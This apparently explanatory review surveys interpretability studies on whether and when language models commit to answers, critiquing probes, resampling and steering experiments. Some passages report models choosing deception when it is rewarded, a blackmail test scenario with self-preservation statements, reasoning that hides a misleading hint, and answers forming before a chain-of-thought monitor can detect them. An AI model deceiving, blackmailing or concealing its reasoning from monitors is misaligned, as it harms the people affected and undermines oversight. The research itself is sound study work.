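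Another method, which takes less compute, interrupts the model after each sentence and forces an immediate answer. It missed that jump. After sentence 13 the model had a good plan but no result yet, so a forced answer was still wrong.

In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) measured how much the two methods' results can differ. At 90 points where a small reasoning model already had the right answer, they inserted a false correction giving a wrong one. The model was right 32.2% of the time when forced to answer immediately afterwards, and 93.6% of the time when allowed to continue reasoning, which is almost as often as without the insertion.

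This matters for the best-known evidence that answers form abruptly. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after each sentence in 3,119 chains of thought by gpt-oss-20b. The largest rise in confidence at a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and it often came well before the end. But confidence in a forced answer can also jump because the model has finished a calculation, even when sampling doesn't affect the result. If a model multiplying 24 by 17 gets 408 in every run, the resampled probability of 408 is close to 1 from the first word, but the forced answer jumps only when the multiplication is finished. Scalena and colleagues also kept only chains in which confidence rose by at least half, so every one contained a large rise somewhere.

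In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that they could decode two large models' final answers from activations long before a monitor reading the chain of thought could identify them, especially on easy questions.

### Abrupt choices and gradual ones

No calculation makes either honesty or deception the correct choice, so choosing whether to deceive someone is closer to choosing the sentiment of a review than working out a sum is. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, placed four reasoning models in five situations that rewarded deception, such as selling a car with hidden defects. They kept cases in which the same starting point had led to both honest and deceptive runs, and sampled 50 continuations from each selected sentence, about 1.46 million in all.

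In 16.0% to 58.2% of deceptive runs, depending on the model, a single sentence raised the chance of deception by more than 30 percentage points. On average, the first such sentence came between 57% and 67% of the way through the reasoning. The other deceptive runs had no jump of that size at the points tested, but the chance of deception didn't necessarily rise gradually in all of them. If a model deceives in 80% of runs from some starting point, the chance of deception can rise by only 20 points in a deceptive run but has to fall by 80 in an honest one. That could be why GPT-OSS-20B had large jumps in 71.0% of its honest runs and only 16.0% of its deceptive ones.

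Merrill and Srivastava tested only 14 or 15 sentences per run and concentrated on the stretch with the steepest rise. This finds jumps efficiently, but it is a poor way to measure how common slow drifts are.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) give the clearest case of drift. They gave a reasoning model exam questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and chose 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first sentence of each chain, then the first two, and so on, into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations each time. The share of continuations that reached the hinted answer usually grew gradually as they copied more sentences, with no single sentence responsible. The hint had biased many small choices, such as whether to go back and check. The word "Wait" appeared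 30% less often when the model had seen the hint.

The researchers selected all 40 chains because they ended at the hinted answer, so the curves had to rise, though not necessarily gradually. A review could become hostile in much the same way if something in the prompt made each remark slightly more likely to be a complaint.

Macar and colleagues also developed a measure that would suit reviews. When they removed a sentence from a chain of thought, the model often wrote the same idea again later. Their *resilience* score counts how many times they had to resample before the idea stopped reappearing. In a test scenario where models could resort to blackmail, statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts and had almost no effect on the outcome. Sentences that laid out the plan had a larger effect.

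A researcher could likewise remove the sentence about the lukewarm soup from the Harbour Grill review and resample from that point. Model A would still write a hostile review 91% of the time, with a different complaint, compared with only 56% for Model B.

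## Predicting an attribute before the first token

Zur and colleagues' probes predicted outcomes from activations partway through a text. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict six attributes of a response from the activations at the end of the prompt. They count better-than-chance predictions as evidence of "response planning" and conclude that models plan at least part of a response before writing any of it.

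### Six attributes

| Attribute | The model's task | What the probe predicts | Chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | Follow a general instruction | Number of tokens | |
| Reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem in numbered steps | Number of steps | |
| Animal character | Continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal | Which of four animals | 25% |
| Multiple-choice answer | Explain briefly, then pick one of five options | The option | 20% |
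| Answer confidence | Analyse a hard question, then answer it | Whether the answer is right | 50% |
| Factual consistency | Discuss a statement, then support it or express doubt | Whether that stance fits the facts | 50% |

The researchers dropped both stories that named the animal in the first two words and responses that opened with the chosen option. Otherwise, a probe could have succeeded just by predicting the next token.

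The researchers tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and their base versions, which had no chat training. Each probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer. The researchers split the examples 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets, and searched for the best model layer to read and the best probe size.

For length, Dong and colleagues report the *Spearman correlation*, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they match and about 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.85 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct and 0.57 for its base version. On prompts from a different dataset, the correlations fell to 0.64 and 0.30. They suggest that chat training strengthens the planning of a response's structure. Their Qwen results for reasoning steps don't fit this, since the base model scored 0.84 and the chat model 0.82. On the four classification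 tasks, the probes beat chance on both familiar and new datasets.

According to the appendix, the researchers got more examples by cutting responses off a few tokens before the key information, such as the animal's name, and recording the activations there too. They kept each original and its shortened copies in the same split, which implies that the test data also contained shortened copies. If so, the overall scores partly measure predictions made just before that information appeared.

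Separate tests at evenly spaced positions avoid this problem. For the animal and for answer confidence, accuracy was high at the start of the response, lower in the middle and high again near the end. Dong and colleagues propose that models first outline the response, then attend to local wording, and finally return to the overall plan.

The study used greedy decoding, so any prefix of a response fixed the rest of it. The dip therefore reflects a fall in the probe's ability to extract the outcome from the activations at a single token, not a change in how settled the outcome was. This may be because information about the prompt fades from those activations as the model writes. Bulut found such fading in a small reasoning model, where a probe that predicted success on maths problems fairly well after four tokens was close to chance after sixteen. The probe may recover near the end simply because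 the text has begun to reveal the answer.

Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate their response's length in tokens before answering. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and the chat models' estimates correlated only slightly better. The researchers conclude that activations contain planning information that models cannot report. But the probes were trained on many measured responses, while the models had no comparable training in counting their own tokens. The estimates also came from a separate run with a different prompt, so they were not strictly estimates of the responses that the researchers measured.

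### One response per prompt

Greedy decoding gives each prompt exactly one response, so the prompt determines which animal appears in a story. A good enough probe could therefore predict the animal every time, but this would not show that the model had chosen between a squirrel and a rabbit when both were possible.

Suppose a model writes favourable reviews 55% of the time for half the restaurants and 45% of the time for the rest, and greedy decoding always produces the more likely sentiment. A probe that distinguishes the two groups of restaurants would predict the sentiment of greedy reviews with 100% accuracy. On sampled reviews, the same probe would be right only 55% of the time, and no probe at the end of the prompt could do better.

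Dong and colleagues acknowledge the problem but defend greedy decoding as an approximation to the average over samples. As extensions, they propose averaging an attribute over perhaps ten samples or training the probe to predict the whole distribution. The approximation can fail badly, as in Stewart's days-of-the-week example, where greedy decoding always gives the kind of answer that only a minority of samples give.

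A probe can predict sampled outcomes accurately even when the model has no plan. Suppose that in the nine-remark model, each remark has an 80% chance of being favourable for some restaurants and a 20% chance for the others. In 98% of reviews, most of the remarks will then have the more likely tone. A probe that detected only which tone was more likely for the next remark would therefore predict the tone of the whole review 98% of the time, even though nothing in the network represents the whole review.

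### What the text gives away

A probe may also succeed by detecting the prompt's topic. A story that opens in a park may well continue with a squirrel, and someone who has read a few of the model's stories could guess this from the prompt. Dong and colleagues compared their probes with random guessing, which doesn't rule out this explanation. A stricter baseline is a predictor trained only on the prompt's text.

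Many of these comparisons use *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a probe gives two favourable reviews scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three hostile ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the favourable review scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Always predicting the more common outcome doesn't raise AUROC, though it can raise accuracy. If 90% of reviews are favourable, a probe that always predicts "favourable" is 90% accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5.

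In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used probes at the end of the prompt to predict whether a model would solve a problem. Their main text baseline was TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. For greedy answers by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe's AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for TF-IDF and 0.61 for question length. But for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, question length alone had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the probe.

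Simple baselines come close to probes, or beat them, in other studies too. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that predicted with 98.2% accuracy whether a question fell before or after a model's training cutoff. Text features reached about 95%, because the year mentioned in the question nearly always gave the answer. When the target was the correctness of the model's answer, activations added about 3 percentage points or less to the best prompt baseline. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that, under transfer to new conditions, a baseline of four difficulty features, including the number of premises and prompt length, beat every probe that read activations before the answer.

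The result also depends on how good the text predictor is. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tried to predict whether a small model called Ouro would solve logic puzzles, using the first 48 tokens of its reasoning. A probe on Ouro's activations scored 0.758, while a TF-IDF predictor using the same text scored 0.641, so the activations seemed to contain extra information. But DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned for the task, scored 0.770 from the text alone.

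In principle, no probe can beat every text predictor, because the prompt and the weights determine the activations, and a predictor that simulated the network could recover anything the probe can. If a probe beats word counts, the network has computed something that word counts miss. That something may be a leaning towards one outcome, or just a better understanding of the prompt. Comparing the probe with one trained on another model's activations, as Zur and colleagues did with Gemma, helps distinguish the two.

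Researchers can also match the prompts. For the story task, they could collect pairs of nearly identical openings that lead to different animals. A probe that relies on the park setting would fail on such pairs. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports a related test of probes that classify what a user's request requires, using 220 requests with deliberately misleading words. The probes classified 60% of them correctly on all three scales in the study, compared with 36% to 39% for three text baselines. This is good evidence that the probes don't rely on surface wording, though the labels described the requests and not the model's responses.

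### Predicting the odds

A probe at the end of the prompt can at best predict p₀, so it makes sense to train it on an estimate of that probability rather than on a single outcome. Lugoloobi and colleagues did this for competition math problems, sampling 50 answers per problem from smaller models and five from GPT-OSS-20B. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured success rates was 0.64, compared with 0.47 for TF-IDF and 0.27 for question length.

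For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as the researchers raised the model's reasoning effort from low to high. They take this to mean that success becomes harder to predict from the activations. Part of the drop may come from the labels, since a success rate estimated from five answers is noisy, and the noise matters more if extra reasoning brings most rates close to 100%.

Response length poses a similar problem. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, generated 16 responses to each prompt with two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Individual responses typically differed from their prompt's median length by 11.5% to 18.2%, and on some prompts the longest was two to four times the median. They therefore trained one probe on the median of the 16 lengths and another on their whole distribution. Both had lower average errors than earlier methods trained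 on the length of a single response, and the probe trained on the distribution did best.

Their results for Qwen also show how much of the variation in length comes from the prompt. All figures are average distances in tokens:

| Task | Error if every prompt gets the same prediction | Error of the best probe | Distance of single responses from their prompt's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 30 | 33 |
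| Coding | 56 | 32 | 25 |
| Long texts | 146 | 51 | 57 |
| Chat | 265 | 114 | 56 |

The first two columns of figures measure errors in predicting the median response length for each prompt. In chat, length varies far more between prompts than between responses to the same prompt, since some questions need a sentence and others an essay. Dong and colleagues found high correlations for length using general instructions of this kind, so their results may mostly reflect how long a response each prompt required. In mathematics and coding, sampling accounts for a larger part of the differences in length.

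### Between prompts and within a prompt

The split of variance between prompts and token draws, applied above to Zur's restaurant reviews, follows an exact formula for any yes-or-no attribute. If p̄ is the average of p₀ over all prompts, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = Var(p₀) + E[p₀(1 − p₀)]

The left side is the total variance, Var(p₀) is the variance between prompts, and the last term is the average variance within a prompt. In the example with rates of 55% and 45%, the total is 0.25 and the variance between prompts is 0.05² = 0.0025, or 1% of the total. The other 99% is due to sampling, even though a probe could score perfectly on greedy reviews.

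Estimating this split takes several samples per prompt, and using only a few makes prompts look more important than they are. If every prompt had a p₀ of 0.5, the observed shares in sets of ten reviews would still differ by chance, so prompts would appear to account for 10% of the variance. A researcher can correct for this by subtracting the variance expected from sampling error.

Bulut derives a similar split for AUROC. Each comparison pairs a positive example with a negative one, and the two may come from the same prompt or from different prompts. If λ is the share of pairs from the same prompt, then

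AUROC = λ × AUROC within prompts + (1 − λ) × AUROC between prompts

A probe that reads the end of the prompt gives the same score to every response to that prompt. All pairs within a prompt are therefore ties, so the probe's AUROC within prompts is exactly 0.5, however good the probe is.

Suppose a model writes 100 reviews of each of two restaurants, and 90 of the first restaurant's reviews and 10 of the second's are favourable. A probe that gives all reviews of the first restaurant the same score, and all reviews of the second the same lower score, has an overall AUROC of 0.90. AUROC compares each favourable review with each unfavourable one, which makes 10,000 pairs. In 18% of them, both reviews are of the same restaurant, and the probe's AUROC is 0.5. In the rest, the reviews are of different restaurants, and its AUROC is 0.99. The probe can't predict which ten of the first restaurant's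 reviews will be unfavourable.

When there is only one response per prompt, as in Dong and colleagues' study, λ is zero and the score measures only differences between prompts. Such a score can be high. Bulut ranked 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 according to how often the *other* attempts at the same problem succeeded. This gave an AUROC of 0.873 without using the question or the solution. Published probes of reasoning models' activations score between 0.79 and 0.95.

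After the first few tokens, a probe can in principle distinguish runs of the same prompt. Kirin tested this on pairs of answers to the same logic puzzle, one right and one wrong. After 48 tokens of reasoning, the probe gave the right answer the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs. A TF-IDF baseline using the text of those 48 tokens reached 75%, so the difference was also visible in the text.

Kirin's further checks suggest that both predictors may have been detecting signs that the model would answer early. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong answer appeared earlier in its text than the right answer did in its text, and only 52% of the time otherwise. Bulut found little information of this kind in mathematics, and most of it came from three of 22 problems.

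### Speaking or staying silent

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) used a text baseline to study an assistant's choice between speaking and staying silent. The assistant follows a conversation between several people and might speak, for instance, to correct a mistake. Speaking is the right choice at only about 13% of the moments in the dataset. The model, Qwen3-8B, can either answer at once or write a chain of thought first.

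Without reasoning, the original model spoke at nearly every opportunity, so its decisions hardly varied. Mendi and Bent therefore fine-tuned a version to give the decision directly. A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted this version's decisions with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for a TF-IDF predictor using the conversation text. For the original model with reasoning, the AUROCs before the first token were 0.664 for the probe and 0.631 for the TF-IDF predictor.

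| Position in the reasoning | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|
| Before it begins | 0.664 |
| One quarter to three quarters through | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| At the end | 0.976 |

The score of 0.997 is expected, as Mendi and Bent acknowledge. The fine-tuned model's decision is its first token, and the network computes that token's probability from the activations at the end of the prompt, so some layer has to contain the decision. The score is therefore little evidence of whether models choose attributes in advance when those attributes appear much later in a text, which Dong and colleagues' tasks were designed to test.

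The low score before reasoning is more informative, because the researchers controlled for several things that can inflate a probe's score. They compared conversations of the same type, chose the layer without using the test data and trained further probes on shuffled labels. They conclude that the decision forms during the reasoning, mostly near its end. But they tested only four positions in the reasoning, on 196 examples with shortened conversations. In full conversations, the probe had a modest advantage over the text before reasoning began.

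The result is also compatible with two different mechanisms, either of which could leave a probe near the text baseline. The model might reach the same decision in every run, but only after working out something that the early activations don't contain, as with the total of a long sum. Or the decision might vary between runs because the model samples different reasoning. Running each conversation ten times and measuring how often the decision changes would show which explanation is right.

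Mendi and Bent also trained a probe to classify what the conversation lacked, such as a definition or a source, into one of five categories. Before the model began reasoning, the probe was right about 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels. By the end of the reasoning, its accuracy had dropped to 34%. The activations therefore held considerable information about the conversation before they held much about the decision to speak. A researcher who had probed only for the category could have mistaken this information about the prompt for a plan to speak.

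### How far ahead

*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) measured how far ahead a model's activations predict its output, and how this changes as the text grows. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to guess the heights of random British adults, one after another. Each model wrote 69 sequences of 60 guesses under greedy decoding, with a different starting number each time. The researchers then used regression to predict later guesses from the activations at earlier tokens, and reported R², the share of the variation in a later guess that the regression accounts for.

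Predictions were best for the nearest tokens and much worse for tokens further ahead. Yan and colleagues then fixed the distance at eight tokens, or about three guesses, and predicted from successively later points in the sequence. R² rose as the models generated more text, reaching nearly 0.8 for Llama and almost 1 for Qwen.

They explain this with Bayes' rule. A person's prompt differs from text the model would produce, so at first many continuations seem plausible and the model's general tendencies have a strong influence. As the model adds its own text, the context becomes more like what it would produce, and fewer continuations remain plausible. An early plan may therefore be a "false first step" that the model soon abandons, while later plans last longer.

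Repetition could produce the same rise in R² without any planning. Greedy decoding tends to fall into loops, and once a sequence of numbers repeats, earlier numbers predict later ones almost perfectly. Predicting each guess from the numbers already written would test this, but the paper does not report such a baseline. It also reports how well the regressions fit the 69 sequences but does not mention any held-out sequences. Because the activations had more than 3,500 dimensions, the regressions could have overfit.

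In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues looked for false first steps in the models' outputs. They gave each model 64 random numbers from a bell curve with a known mean and asked it to continue, then repeated the task with the model's own 64 numbers as the examples. The results were mixed. With its own numbers as examples, Llama's first number was significantly closer to the true mean for three of the seven means tested and significantly further away for two. None of Qwen's seven differences was significant. Llama's results fit the theory well when the mean was 10, with its first number averaging −1.9 after the random numbers and 9.4 after its own.

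Yan and colleagues caution that free text may behave differently from lists of numbers. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) provides some evidence on ordinary text, and it also found that probes could predict only a few tokens ahead. Their accuracy fell with distance, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies. An attribute of the whole text could still be predictable at that distance. For example, a model may be very likely to complain about the Harbour Grill even when its activations don't indicate whether the eighth word will be "soup" or "waiter".

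## Changing the choice by altering activations

A probe may detect information that the network never uses. If steering a model's activations towards hostility makes its reviews more hostile, however, the altered activations can influence the reviews' sentiment.

That doesn't show that the model had already chosen a sentiment. In the model whose reviews open with "Sadly" or "Finally" at even odds, the activations at the end of the prompt contain no finished choice. Pushing them could still raise the probability of "Sadly" from 50% to 90%, which would make most of the reviews hostile, but the first word would still be picked by sampling.

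Steering may even work best when the model has not yet made a choice. If steering multiplies the odds of a hostile review by nine, the probability of one rises from 50% to 90% in an undecided model, but only from 2% to about 16% in the model that praises nearly every restaurant. Zur and colleagues saw something similar in the bookseller's sum, where steering almost stopped working once the model had written "loss".

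If altering the activations doesn't change the choice, the result is also hard to interpret. The researcher may have picked the wrong direction, layer or strength, or the network may hold the same information in several places.

### Whether to call a tool

Many models can call tools, such as a weather service, by writing a request in a set format. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) investigated whether reasoning models have already chosen to call a tool when they start writing their chain of thought. They used two open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks in which each example pairs a user's request with a list of available tools. In When2Call, the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing details or explain that no tool fits. BFCL mixes requests that a listed tool can handle with requests that none can.

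Esakkiraja and colleagues found that linear probes on the activations just before the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would call a tool. The probes' AUROC was above 0.90 for all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 for three. It was lower about 5% of the way through the reasoning and close to 1 at the end. The probes in *Why2Speak* barely beat a text baseline before reasoning began. Esakkiraja and colleagues report no text baseline, so their probes may have detected only whether the listed tools suited the request.

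To test for a causal effect, they averaged the activations before reasoning over the examples that led to a tool call (μ₊) and over those that did not (μ₋). The steering vector was the difference, which they added to the activations h at one layer:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. They steered the model on 100 held-out examples in each direction and counted how often its action changed. The strongest setting was α = ±12, or ±30 for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where the activations were much larger.

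| Model | When2Call, calls prevented | When2Call, calls induced | BFCL, calls prevented | BFCL, calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 49% | 62% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B without reasoning | 18% | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B with reasoning | 11% | 21% | 58% | 79% |

(A later breakdown of the first figure lists 45 changed actions instead of 49.)

As a control, the researchers steered with a vector of similar size from the unrelated task of judging whether statements are true or false. This changed none of the actions, so the effect of the tool-call vector depends on its direction and not only on its size.

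### Flip rates and chance

Esakkiraja and colleagues compared one steered run of each example with one unsteered run, and they don't describe sampling any prompt repeatedly. A flip could therefore come from steering or from random sampling. Suppose a model calls a tool in 60% of unsteered runs of some prompt, and the recorded run included a call. A second unsteered run would omit the call 40% of the time. If another prompt always leads to a call without steering, and steering lowers that to 60%, its flip rate is also 40%.

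The unrelated vector flipped none of the choices, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the flips. If the control runs used random sampling, this result also suggests that the prompts had settled nearly all of the choices. If there were 100 control runs, for example, the rate of chance flips would be below about 3%, at 95% confidence. But the paper doesn't report how many control runs there were or whether they used random sampling.

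The strength of the push is another concern. At α = 1, the formula moves the average example without a tool call to the average of those with one. The weakest setting tested was α = 4, except for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where it was 10. When the models reasoned, α = 4 changed only 3% to 16% of the actions. The strongest pushes moved the activations much further than the natural difference between the two groups, which may affect the output in ways that an ordinary run does not.

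### Steering before and during the reasoning

The researchers took the steering vector from activations before the reasoning, but added it both while the model processed the prompt and while it generated text. The experiment therefore can't isolate an early decision.

Such steering would also affect a model that makes no early decision. Suppose a review consists of 100 independent word choices, each equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. If steering raises the probability of a favourable word to 60% at every choice, about 97% of reviews will have mostly favourable words. Steering only the first choice this way raises the share of such reviews by less than one percentage point compared with no steering.

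Steering changed Qwen3-4B's action more often when the model reasoned first than when it acted straight after the prompt, and more than twice as often on When2Call. This is more consistent with this gradual influence than with an early decision. If steering mainly reversed a decision that the chain of thought then justified, it should work at least as well without reasoning. With reasoning, steering has hundreds more tokens to act on. However, the vector came from runs with reasoning, so the difference may instead arise because it suited runs without reasoning less well.

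Esakkiraja and colleagues also had two other language models classify how the reasoning changed. When steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call, the judges agreed on the category in 58 cases. In 53 of them, the model had invented facts, default values or user wishes to support the call. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote that it couldn't play music. With steering, it wrote that it should set the volume to 100, and did so.

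The researchers interpret such text as rationalisation of a decision that steering had already changed. But the steered text could also have caused the call. Once the reasoning includes the claim that setting the volume is correct, the model is likely to call the volume tool. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by copying the steered reasoning into an unsteered run. If the model then calls the tool just as often, the text is enough to produce the action. A second test would apply steering only at the end of the prompt and not during the reasoning.

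### Yes-or-no questions

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran a similar experiment on five small chat models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions after a short chain of thought sampled at temperature 0.7. For example, they judged whether a sentence about a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone contained an anachronism.

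Probes on the last token before the chain of thought predicted the answer with an AUROC of at least 0.988 for anachronisms and for judgements about social behaviour. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.96 for sports questions and 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. The models may have worked out the deduction answers as they wrote, which would explain why the probes were weaker on that task and why written reasoning improved accuracy most there.

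Cox and colleagues then steered activations along the probe's direction. In every combination of model and task, this changed more answers than steering with the same strength in random directions orthogonal to it. Random steering still changed many answers, often approaching the 50% flip rate expected from random answers. They also tested a steering strength of zero, which shows how often sampling alone changes an answer.

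The steering began only after the prompt and continued through every generated token, including the answer, so it never altered the activations in which the probe had found the early answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that part of the effect may come from the steering directly favouring the word "yes" or "no" at the end. They suggest stopping the steering before the final answer, which would remove this direct effect while still steering the reasoning.

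They argue that steering did more than disrupt the models, because some steered texts argued coherently from a false premise, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. But in a random sample of 200 steered wrong answers, the judge model classified only 47 this way. It classified 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow, which looks more like general disruption. The sample covered a range of steering strengths, and such incoherence became more common as the steering got stronger.

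Changing the text instead of the activations gives clearer evidence about when the answers formed. When Cox and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with three dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so most answers didn't depend on the written reasoning. When they substituted reasoning that implied the wrong answer, 52% to 78% of answers about anachronisms changed. Later text can therefore overturn a model's strong early leaning, although the model would seldom write such misleading text itself.

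### Why steering fails on one reasoning model

Cox and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before it answers. Steering changed hardly any more answers than random pushes did, even for anachronisms, where a probe predicted the answer with an AUROC above 0.9. The researchers suggest that in such models the written reasoning influences the final answer more than the early leaning does.

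That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B also write long chains of thought, and steering changed many of their actions. One relevant difference is that GPT-OSS 20B is a *mixture of experts*, a network that sends each token through only some of its parts. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they thought it needed a different technique. Cox and colleagues may therefore have failed to steer it because their method didn't suit it.

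The tasks also differ in how clear the right answer is, and steering has more effect when both actions are defensible. An iPhone at Iwo Jima is an anachronism however long the model reasons, but whether to call a tool can be less clear. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B normally searched for one. Under steering, it generated reasoning that the tool might need the name of the state, then asked the user for more details.

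The steering strengths can't be compared directly across the studies, because the same α changes the activations by different amounts when the vectors differ in length. A more direct comparison would be to steer GPT-OSS 20B on the tool-calling benchmarks, where Esakkiraja and colleagues found that probes could predict the model's actions before it reasoned.

### A measured choice without an intervention

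Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, sampled the same prompts repeatedly but didn't alter any activations. Jo told Qwen3-8B that the car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash a car. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be at the car wash. Jo used five system prompts (background instructions placed before the question), each with reasoning on and off. Jo ran each of the ten set-ups 20 times at temperature 0.7 and once with greedy decoding.

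The model recommended walking in 85% to 100% of the sampled runs in each set-up, and in all ten greedy runs. By this measure, the prompt largely determined the answer. In an earlier version of the experiment, reasoning seemed to help only because a length limit cut off 31 answers before the model gave a recommendation.

Jo then examined 22 runs with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions in words about another model's activations. Jo gave the oracle activations from just before the recommendation and asked whether Qwen3-8B was going to say "walk" or "drive". The oracle answered "walk" for 15 of the 22 runs, but for only 4 of 23 unrelated texts. Its accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the question. On 16 walking runs, with activations that included the recommendation itself, the oracle was right 11 times when asked this question and only twice when asked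 an open question about what the model would answer.

This is weak evidence that the model had chosen before reasoning. In runs with a chain of thought, the position just before the recommendation can come after a lot of reasoning. At the start of the response, the oracle answered "walk" for 6 of the 16 walking runs. A difference that large from the 4 in 23 would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

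The oracle also answered "walk" for five of the six runs that went on to recommend *driving*. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that reasoning occasionally overrides it late. But the oracle read activations immediately before the word that stated the recommendation, by which point any override should mostly have happened. It may have detected that the question was about a short trip, which is true in every run.

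### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets allow a cleaner test, because researchers can intervene at the end of the first line and look for an effect at the end of the second. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The Anthropic team analysed the model's activations with a *transcoder*, an auxiliary network that imitates part of a model's computation using a large set of *features*. Few features are active at any moment, and each ideally responds to one concept. At the line break, before the model had written the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. According to *What's the Plan* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), when the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".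 Suppressing them changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

The team also suppressed both words and injected a feature for "green" at one position at a time. This had an effect only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a feature for a planned word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. *Planning or Improvisation* (Jacopin, 2026) notes that the team gave no figure for the strength of the steering and found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined.

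The 70% rate of lines ending in "green" is easier to interpret than the flip rates for tool calls. A tool call may have been fairly likely without steering, but few lines would end in "green" by chance, so nearly all of the 70% must be due to the injection. The injection was also made at a single position, so the result can't come from steering that accumulates over the whole line.

### Are several candidates a decision?

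Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, which suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku had prepared two endings by then. Whether it had chosen between them depends on how often sampled lines end in each word. If 98% ended in "rabbit", the prompt would have settled the word, and "habit" would be a rejected alternative. If the lines split evenly, sampling would decide between them, even though the model had planned for both.

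In the second case, a random draw may select the plan well before the end of the line. After "His hunger was", the sampler might pick "like", which leads towards "like a starving rabbit", or "a", which leads towards "a powerful habit". The final word would then follow from that plan.

The answer can also differ between attributes of the same line. Because a good couplet must rhyme with "grab it", the first line almost fixes the rhyme sound, but it may not fix the particular word.

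The injection experiment shows that a feature for one word *can* control the end of the line if researchers make it strong enough. In an ordinary run, the features for both candidate words may have moderate strength and only set each word's probability, so the experiment can't determine which case applies.

### The same test on open models

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. An internal representation must cause the model to produce a particular word or concept later, which the paper calls *forward planning*. It must also cause the model to write a context that leads up to that word or concept, which the paper calls *backward planning*. A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", but this is backward planning only if the representation also helps to produce the "is" that comes before "Austin".

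They found both on a simple task. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest Qwen3 model they steered (14 billion parameters) had active features for "accountant". These features helped it write "an" instead of "a", and switching them off made "an" less likely.

The result was weaker for couplets. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for one rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the largest model normally rhymed about 60% of the time. But the words leading up to the rhyme did not make the new sound more likely. The models seemed to retrieve the rhyme only as they approached the end of the second line.

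Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average difference in activations between first lines with two different rhymes, multiplied it by 1.5 and added it at a single token. They sampled 50 second lines for each prompt. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the second line's rhyme in all the models, and often changed earlier words in that line too. After a line about a bird's wing, one model normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

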